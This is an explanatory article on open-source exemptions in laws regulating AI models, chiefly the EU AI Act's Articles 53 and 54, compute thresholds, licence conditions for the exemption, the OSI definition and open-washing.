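# Open-source exemptions in laws that regulate AI models

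## How model weights are released and how laws regulate models

An open-source exemption in an AI law removes some legal duties from developers who let the public download, use and change their models. Several governments now regulate AI models as well as the products that companies build on them. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company that develops one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products) must notify the European Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor its use, change it or switch it off. After publishing a model, a company can't do these things with the copies people download, so lawmakers have had to decide which duties still make sense.

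### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is useful, and their final values determine how the model behaves. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that they fill 1.56 terabytes. Producing such a file takes enormous computing power, but copying it costs almost nothing.

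Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without asking anyone. For example, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that CAISI sent no queries to Z.ai's own service, so Z.ai could not observe the tests.

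A downloader can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training it a little further on new data, such as a hospital's records or a company's code. Merging means combining the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them. The downloader can then publish the result, and many do. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey.

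Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can cheaply undo this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers who publish weights permanently lose the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. AISI also lists benefits for users, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their own tasks, and depend on it without the risk that a provider will alter or discontinue it.

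Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, so most people who use it rent it from a hosting company. Seven such companies were already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. Most downloads are of much smaller models. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The laws on advanced models are mostly about models with more than 100 billion parameters.

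### From hosted access to full release

Developers can share a model to very different degrees. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 only as a hosted service, so users send requests to servers and the weights stay private. It was the highest-scoring model available to the public in early December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 with conditions. A company that sells access to AI models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. As Willison points out, Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model of nearly a trillion parameters, on looser terms. Tunguz (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard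 software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including for profit.

Even when a model's licence is permissive, outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it unless the developer also releases the training code and data, which few developers do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. Mozilla's example of a full release is Apertus, a national model from September 2025. A Swiss public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. No frontier company has since made a comparable release.

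A model's licence limits what users may lawfully do with it, but not what they are able to do once they have the weights. Some exemptions also depend on the licence, and the EU AI Act has its own test of which licences count as open. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to argue that regulators should worry more about access to the weights than about licence terms. That seems right for the risk of misuse, because a criminal who has downloaded Kimi K3 or Inkling can ignore its licence.

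### Duties on developers and duties on uses

A law can regulate a particular use of AI or the model itself. If an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, a law on that use can require whoever supplies or operates the system to check it for bias and keep a person in charge. The EU AI Act has rules of this kind, and they apply whether the model inside the system is open or closed. A law on the model can require its developer to test it, document it and report accidents, and these duties can apply before anyone has decided to use the model for anything. Open-source exemptions matter mainly for this second type of duty.

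Those who prefer to regulate uses argue that harm depends heavily on circumstances. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or an attacker exploit them, and the weights are the same in both cases. Slater (2026) takes this view in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, drawing on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that safety is not a property of a model alone. But rules on use only work on users whom the authorities can find and who have some reason to comply. Someone who runs a model privately to attack a computer network meets neither condition. The main reason for placing duties on the developer is that it is a known company and can run tests before release that later users are unlikely to repeat. This reason applies to open models as much as to closed ones.

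### Four ways to treat open release

Once a law does put duties on developers, it can deal with open release in four ways, and some laws combine them.

Lawmakers can write an express exemption into a law. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from certain obligations if their "providers", the developers that put them on the market, meet its conditions. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the class the Act regulates most strictly. Lawmakers have also used such exemptions outside AI. A 2025 California law required makers of operating systems to ask for a user's age during account setup. Volunteer projects that maintain versions of Linux often have no accounts, so, as Slater recounts, legislators revised the rules to exempt anyone who distributes software under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. An express exemption gives developers certainty,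 but who qualifies depends heavily on how the law defines "open".

A law can also treat open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both. This approach avoids disputes over how to define an open model. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot perform duties that require continuing control, such as monitoring users.

Slater prefers duties that match what each party knows and controls. He objects to rules that assume one company governs everything that happens downstream, but he does not want open developers to be fully exempt. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models makes a similar adjustment. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because they can hardly monitor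 the weights after release. However, a developer loses control because it chose to publish, so a law that based duties only on control would require the least of a developer just when its decision became irreversible. Imposing duties before release partly addresses this problem.

Laws that take the remaining approach set a size threshold and do not mention openness. Most open models fall outside these laws because they or their developers are too small. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only models above a certain amount of training compute and places its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large company that publishes a very large model gets no relief for making it open.

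### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like it as a measure of size because a developer can estimate it in advance, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The usual approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

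For a model with 100 billion (10<sup>11</sup>) parameters and 10 trillion (10<sup>13</sup>) training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is a little below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, and well below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula includes only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens has the same result, 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A model's total parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to whether it exceeds a threshold.

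Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, includes the finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI systems within a year or less. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers the largest training runs in any given year, but models with a particular dangerous ability can eventually fall below it.

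### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka measures the gap by finding how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January at four months.

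Government testers tend to find a wider gap between open and closed models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, but it performed only about as well overall as a closed model from the previous December. CAISI had earlier estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. The choice of test explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The longer estimates are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

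The ability that worries governments most here is cyberattack. AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones in this ability by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months. AISI treats the lag as roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an ability that closed developers can still monitor becomes available to anyone, without the same safeguards.

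Use of open-weight models has grown quickly. On OpenRouter, they handled 78% of all tokens in the last full week of November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending because they cost much more per token. At Vercel, which runs a similar service for software developers, the open share was 56% in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Among business customers of the data company Databricks, the share was lower but rose faster, from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). All three services make it easy to switch between models, and their figures exclude the very large number of people who use a chatbot in its maker's own app, so the open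 share of all AI use is certainly smaller than OpenRouter's 78%.

Many open models are Chinese, including some released under American names. Most open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's report on Hugging Face's summer survey. An American or European law on model developers will often involve both a company in China that trained the original model and a local company that modified it.

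## Which EU duties are lifted for open models and which remain

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four provisions of the Act that ease the rules for open source. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for the authorities, giving information to companies that build the model into products, and, if the provider is outside the EU, appointing a representative inside it. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. If the model has systemic risk, all five of these duties apply. The other two provisions, Articles 2(12) and 25(4), concern AI systems and the components of high-risk systems, and they offer model developers much less.

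### The duties one by one

Under Article 53(1)(a), the provider keeps technical documentation ready in case the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model and how well it performed. AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, includes Annex XI, which sets the minimum contents. These are the architecture, the number of parameters and the licence, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the training data, the computing power used for training, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

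Article 53(1)(b) requires a second document to help downstream integrators understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. The provider must supply it without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Annex XII lists the document's minimum contents, which include the software and hardware the model works with, the maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

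Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions.

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which affects how they collect training data. The law generally lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, but copyright holders can opt out. The policy must cover how the provider finds and respects these opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) also requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

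In the table below, the two middle columns are for models without systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes, with more detail on testing |
| Information for downstream integrators, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
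| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for non-EU providers, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, Article 52 | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity, Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

An open-source provider does not have to prepare a file for the authorities, but it must respond if they contact it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request information from any provider of a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model.

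### The reasons for the exemptions

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for the exemptions, both from recital 102, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. The first is that open-source models can contribute to research and innovation and help the EU economy grow. The second is that they count as highly transparent if the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. On this view, a provider that has already made its model public need not write separate documents about it. Recital 103 excludes from the exemptions models that the provider charges for, directly or in certain indirect ways.

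The transparency reason explains why lawmakers lifted these duties and kept the others, whereas economic growth could justify lifting almost any duty. According to the European Commission's online text of *Recital 104*, releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or about how the provider complied with copyright law. A newspaper that has opted out of AI training can hardly tell from a model's weights whether the developer used its articles, but the public summary of the training data gives it a place to start looking.

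Transparency is a less convincing reason for lifting the duty to appoint an EU representative. Much of a representative's work concerns technical documentation, which an open-source provider does not have to write. But representatives also check that the provider has a copyright policy and has published its summary, and they give the AI Office a contact in the EU. An open-source developer in China or the United States still has the copyright and summary duties but does not need anyone in the EU to answer for them.

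### What weights and a model card reveal

A model card is a description that a developer publishes alongside a model, usually covering its purpose, performance and limitations. *Recital 89* encourages model cards for open-source components other than general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models must publish similar information to qualify for the exemption. The European Commission interprets this as including at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

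That is close to what integrators would have received under Article 53(1)(b). They can find the architecture and number of parameters in the released files and can read the licence. The main Annex XII item they may not get is the description of the training data and how the provider curated it.

The conditions for the exemption leave out much of the technical documentation meant for authorities. A provider can meet them without explaining its design choices or disclosing how it filtered its data, how it checked the data for bias, or how much energy it used. It also does not have to publish the number of training tokens, which outsiders would need to estimate the training compute. Mozilla found that developers seldom volunteer details of their training data.

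Anyone can test a model with open weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and an independent test is usually better evidence of what a model can do than the developer's own results. Publishing the weights can therefore replace much of the documentation about a model's abilities, but it is a poor substitute for documentation about how the developer made the model.

Lawmakers were also inconsistent about training data. They kept the public summary because a release reveals too little about the data, yet they lifted the requirement to describe the same data in both documents. The transparency reason supports nearly all of the exemption from Article 53(1)(b) but only part of the exemption from Article 53(1)(a). The practical loss is probably modest, since the technical documentation would not have been public anyway and the Commission can still ask for information about a particular model. But the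 Commission loses a file written at the time of training, before staff leave or forget the details.

### Open-source systems and research

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. For example, the weights of Kimi K3 are a model, and a chatbot that runs on them is a system. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the entire Act, with three exceptions. The first is high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The second is practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as most uses of AI to detect employees' emotions at work. The third is systems with transparency duties under Article 50, which include chatbots and programs that generate images, audio, video or text.

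These are nearly all the systems that the Act regulates. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The exemption changes little for an open-source spam filter, for instance, because even a closed one has hardly any duties. One of the few duties that Article 2(12) can lift is supporting AI literacy among staff. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) reasonably calls the exception "surprisingly limited". It also doesn't help a developer that publishes only weights, because weights alone are not a system.

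Two further provisions exempt research, whatever the licence. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Neither exclusion helps much once a developer has released a model for general use. If any business may download the model and make money with it, research is not its sole purpose. The developer could restrict the licence to research, but the Commission does not accept such a licence as open source. If the research exclusion then did not apply, the developer would have all the duties of a closed provider. A university that publishes weights outside any commercial activity may still escape the duties, because it has not placed the model on the market as the Act defines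 this.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 Omnibus

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use. It had no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models and no open-source exemption.

In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament added an exemption for open-source AI components, unless they formed part of a high-risk system, a prohibited one or one with transparency duties. It expressly excluded "foundation models", its term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The provider of an open foundation model would have had the same duties as a closed competitor, including risk management, technical documentation and registration in an EU database.

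In December 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on more lenient rules. They divided general-purpose models into two classes, reserved the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk, and lifted the documentation duties from open-source models without it. Parliament had also wanted a public summary of copyrighted training material. The final law requires a public summary of all training content, including for open models. Parliament's exemption for components became the exemption for systems in Article 2(12), with the same three limits.

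In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but left Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 unchanged. The European Commission's online text of the Act labels every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and it labels none in *Article 53*.

On 2 December 2026, new prohibitions took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They apply to open-source image generators too, because the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited practices. A provider breaks the rules if it releases a system for this purpose, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification".

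Whether open developers can comply will depend largely on what counts as a significant modification. If fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards counts, an open developer that trained the model to refuse such requests is fairly safe. If it doesn't count because fine-tuning is now cheap and easy, few open image generators could comply. The Omnibus makes some allowance for open developers. When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take only corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system.

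The Omnibus also rewrote Article 25(4), which requires a company that makes a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical help it needs. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open source. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, which will apply from December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring. An open-source provider that is exempt from writing standard information for integrators may therefore have to negotiate it with some of them individually. It is hard to see how this could work for a developer that doesn't know who has downloaded its model.

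### An example: a small laboratory and a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose a European start-up trains a language model with 7 billion parameters from scratch. In January 2027, it uploads the weights to Hugging Face, free of charge, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

It must first work out whether this is a general-purpose model. The Commission's usual test is whether the model took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission raised this figure after a public consultation, because the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. If the start-up trains on 8 trillion tokens, the compute is:

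6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The model's training compute is above the Commission's figure and about one-thirtieth of the systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the model were trained on only 1 trillion tokens, its compute would be 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and the start-up would probably have no duties under Article 53.

The start-up is the provider, even though Hugging Face hosts the files. Apache 2.0 grants the necessary permissions, so if the start-up also publishes information on the model's architecture and use, it qualifies for the exemption. Article 54 is irrelevant because the company is already in the EU. It must still:

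- write a copyright policy and follow it, which includes respecting opt-outs when it collects data;
- publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template;
- cooperate with the Commission and national authorities when necessary.

The exemption means the start-up does not have to prepare two documents, though it will write much of the document for integrators anyway when it explains how to use the model. The copyright policy will probably be the most demanding remaining duty. The company has to act on it before training starts, since it cannot easily remove an author's work from a finished model.

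If the start-up also runs a public chatbot on the model, it must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, and it must mark the chatbot's output in a machine-readable format. These additional duties apply even if the chatbot is open source too.

The duties on the model apply from the day of release, except that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a small company is €15 million.

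## What counts as open source under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts providers of models released under a "free and open-source licence" from some documentation duties, but does not define the term. Article 53(2) requires the licence to let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Recital 102, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*, comes closest to a definition. It covers licences that let users "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" a model or modified versions of it. A licence can still qualify if it requires users to credit the original provider and redistribute the model under the same or comparable terms.

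The European Commission detailed the Act's requirements in its guidelines of July 2025, which set three conditions. The model's licence must grant four rights, the provider must not monetise the model, and the weights and certain information must be public. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers only since August 2026, so the courts have had little chance to review its interpretation.

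### The licence must grant four rights

The European Commission requires rights of access, use, modification and distribution, and a licence that lacks any of them fails.

Access means that anyone can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may verify users' identities for safety or security reasons, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A provider could probably ask people to confirm their identity before downloading the model, but it could not limit downloads to researchers from approved universities.

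The right of use means that the provider will not rely on its intellectual property to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for using it. Anyone must also be free to alter the model and to share the original or their own version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the authors.

Software licences have long differed on what happens to modified versions. Some oblige anyone who distributes one to use the same terms, a condition known as share-alike. Others let people turn their version into a closed commercial product. Both kinds can qualify, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*

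The Commission also gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence, such as limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbidding distribution of the model, requiring companies with more than a certain number of users to get an additional licence, or requiring separate commercial licences for specific uses. Most of these terms protect the provider's business. The Commission is more lenient towards terms meant to prevent harm, but its guidelines are inconsistent about them.

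### Restrictions on harmful uses

Under paragraph 80 of the guidelines, the licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution and share-alike distribution. A ban on using the model to design weapons fits neither exception, but under paragraph 84 a provider may include specific safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

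The mismatch probably arose during drafting, when the Commission seems to have added an exception for safety terms without rewriting the general rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) lists this exception among the changes between the draft and final guidelines.

The most natural solution is to read paragraph 84 as an exception to paragraph 80, because otherwise paragraph 84's sentences on safety would have no effect. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, takes much the same view. A court might disagree, because Recital 102 mentions conditions on credit and distribution but none on safety, so the exception has no obvious basis in the Act. The exception also departs from what programmers usually mean by "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has for decades refused to approve software licences that exclude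 particular fields of use, even for worthy reasons.

Under paragraph 82, people should be able to release modified versions on different terms, including closed ones, subject to restrictions that paragraph 80 permits. Because paragraph 82 does not mention paragraph 84, a literal reading would let a provider forbid a dangerous use but not require anyone to pass the ban on, so a user could escape it by downloading a slightly modified copy. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended that. A provider could argue that a duty to repeat the ban is a form of share-alike, which paragraph 80 allows.

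The Commission is very likely to accept a licence that bans a short list of grave misuses, such as building biological weapons. It is unlikely to accept one that bans using the model's output to train competing models, because that ban protects the provider rather than the public.

### The provider must not monetise the model

The condition about money appears in recital 103, not in Article 53(2), and recitals explain a law but are not binding. Under recital 103, components that a provider offers "against a price or otherwise monetised" do not benefit from the exemptions, even if the provider makes money only through technical support or other related services. Taken literally, this could exclude a company that gives a model away and sells help with running it, which is how many open-source software companies make money.

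The Commission reads the recital more generously. In its guidelines, it treats these arrangements as monetisation:

- dual licensing, where academic use is free but commercial or large-scale use costs money;
- compulsory purchases of support, training or maintenance in order to get the model;
- paid services so closely tied to the model or its security that the model would not work or be accessible without them;
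- exclusive hosting on the provider's own platform, if users pay for access or see paid advertisements.

The exemption allows optional services if the model remains free and fully usable without them. The Commission's examples include paid support, plug-ins and premium versions with advanced features. A developer can therefore release one model openly and sell a stronger one, but the exemption covers only the open model.

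Selling hosted access to a model should also be acceptable if its weights are free to download, because the Commission objects only to exclusive hosting. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission during the consultation on the guidelines to make clear that paid hosting and fine-tuning under an open licence are not monetisation.

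Paid security updates are harder to classify. Because they concern the model's security, charging for them seems to count as monetisation. But the model works without them, and the Commission lists "update systems" among the optional extras that a provider may sell. A provider that charged for ordinary improvements would have a stronger claim to the exemption than one that charged for repairing a dangerous flaw.

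Personal data can also count as payment. If people must provide it to get the model, the Commission treats this as a charge unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. Recital 103 also allows uses that improve compatibility or interoperability. A developer that requires each downloader's name, employer and email address could fail this step even if its licence qualifies, especially if its sales staff can see that information.

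Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation. EU law defines a microenterprise as a firm with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets.

A developer with no commercial interest in its model may not need the exemption, because the Act's duties apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. According to the Hugging Face guide, EU guidance on product rules normally excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities, and the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, treats free software as non-commercial if its maker does not monetise it. The guide suggests that regulators may treat AI models similarly. But supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge, and the European Commission says in its FAQ that an open-source release can place a model on the market. The exemption is therefore most useful to companies that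 give a model away and make money from something else, such as consulting or cloud services.

### Weights and information must be public

The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, in a format and level of detail that let people exercise the four rights. It doesn't have to release the training data or training code. Publishing the required material is the easiest step for a developer that already posts its models on Hugging Face with a reasonable model card.

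### Seven licences under the test

The verdicts below concern the licence alone. A model with a suitable licence can still fail because of monetisation or missing information.

| Licence | Most important condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notices | Clearly passes |
| Llama 4 Community License | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Clearly fails |
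| Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 | No commercial use | Clearly fails |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Long list of forbidden uses, which modified versions must carry too | Arguable, probably fails |
| Kimi K3 licence | Large companies that sell model access need a separate agreement | Clearly fails |
| Kimi K2 licence | Very large products must display the model's name | Arguable, probably passes |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are the safest licence choices. According to the Hugging Face guide, both are likely to qualify, as is OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models.

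Meta's threshold affects very few companies. It applies only to user numbers in the month before Meta releases the model, so a small company that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights. Even so, the Commission lists thresholds based on user numbers as an example of a disqualifying term, as Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) points out, and it makes no exception for high ones. The Llama 4 licence also withholds some rights from people and companies based in the EU, which conflicts with the right of access.

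The BY-NC licence, which the Canadian company Cohere used for its Command A model in 2025, does not qualify as open source because it forbids commercial use. If the developer also sells commercial licences, the release is dual-licensed and also fails the second step.

Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, are the hardest to judge. Stability AI and its partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion under CreativeML Open RAIL-M in 2022. The licence's ban on exploiting or harming minors easily satisfies paragraph 84. The licence also forbids users to provide medical advice with the model. Bad medical advice is dangerous, but this ban is hard to call proportionate because it applies equally to a hospital that checks every answer. Another term forbids users to "disparage" others, which has little to do with public safety. Users must also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of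 the model, a restriction on use with no necessary link to safety.

Under the final guidelines, which include the safety exception, a RAIL licence with a few narrow prohibitions could qualify. The industry paper said that RAIL licences do not qualify, but it was commenting on the draft, which lacked that exception. The Commission has not explained whether a single disproportionate term disqualifies an otherwise acceptable licence. If it does, most of the older RAIL licences do not qualify.

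Moonshot's licences for Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 show how much the wording matters. K3's licence requires large sellers of model access to sign a separate agreement. That agreement is a commercial licence for a specific use, which is another of the Commission's disqualifying examples. This may matter little for K3, since a model of its size may have systemic risk and so lose the exemption anyway. For K2, released in 2025, Moonshot used the MIT licence with one added condition: products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The Commission dislikes conditions that depend on scale, but this one requires only attribution, which the Commission accepts, and nobody has to pay Moonshot or get its permission.

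### The Open Source AI Definition

The main alternative to the EU test is the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published in October 2024. It is based on four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a system. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and detailed information about the training data. OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) uses the four freedoms to distinguish open-source AI from models with open weights.

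The information must be good enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer has to describe all the data, including how it obtained, selected and filtered them. It must also list any data that are publicly available or for sale and where to find them. It does not have to release the data.

The OSI definition is much stricter than the EU test on code and data. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of 2025 meet the EU's licence requirement because their weights are public under Apache 2.0, but they do not meet OSI's definition because OpenAI kept the training data and code private. The EU is stricter on charging, because it withdraws its exemption from developers who charge for their open-source products, which OSI allows. However, the Commission allows restrictions on harmful uses that OSI does not accept.

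Critics have attacked OSI's definition from both sides. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software, objected that it weakens the meaning of open source by not requiring the data. It argues that someone with only a description of the data cannot fully study a model or retrain it with changes, so two of the four freedoms are incomplete. OSI replies that developers often cannot lawfully publish their data. For example, the data may include medical records, and in some countries a developer may train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. Meta, by contrast, rejected the definition when it came out, arguing that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that older ideas of open source do not fit such complex models. OSI has begun a series of meetings on the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

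The critics' point about retraining is strong in principle but less relevant to the EU exemption, because the Act deals with training data separately, by requiring both open and closed providers to publish a summary of it.

Clifford Chance describes the Commission's template for this summary as generally comprehensive but not technically detailed. For data collected from the web, a provider lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, which isn't enough information to rebuild the model. inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the Act's definition of open source "minimalist" because it doesn't guarantee access to the training data or the practical ability to replicate a model.

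### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming more openness than a release provides. In *L'imprécision mène à « l'open-washing »*, Baba Aissa (2026) writes that many technology companies claim to make open-source AI when they share only the weights. The open-source label attracts developers and goodwill, and under the EU AI Act it can reduce a company's legal obligations.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024) scored more than 45 systems separately on 14 dimensions of openness, including training data, documentation, licensing and means of access. They found that many models described as open source were "open weight" at best, and that providers often withheld information about training and fine-tuning data. Mozilla's more recent check of sixteen open releases suggests that little has changed.

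These studies are good evidence that full openness is rare but weaker evidence of deception, because a model can score badly even if its developer claimed little. Moonshot, for example, accurately calls Kimi K3 "open weight". Critics also sometimes choose poor examples. inno3 names Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as supposedly open models with restrictive terms. That description fits Llama, but Mistral released 7B-Instruct under Apache 2.0, so inno3 can only fault it for missing data and code.

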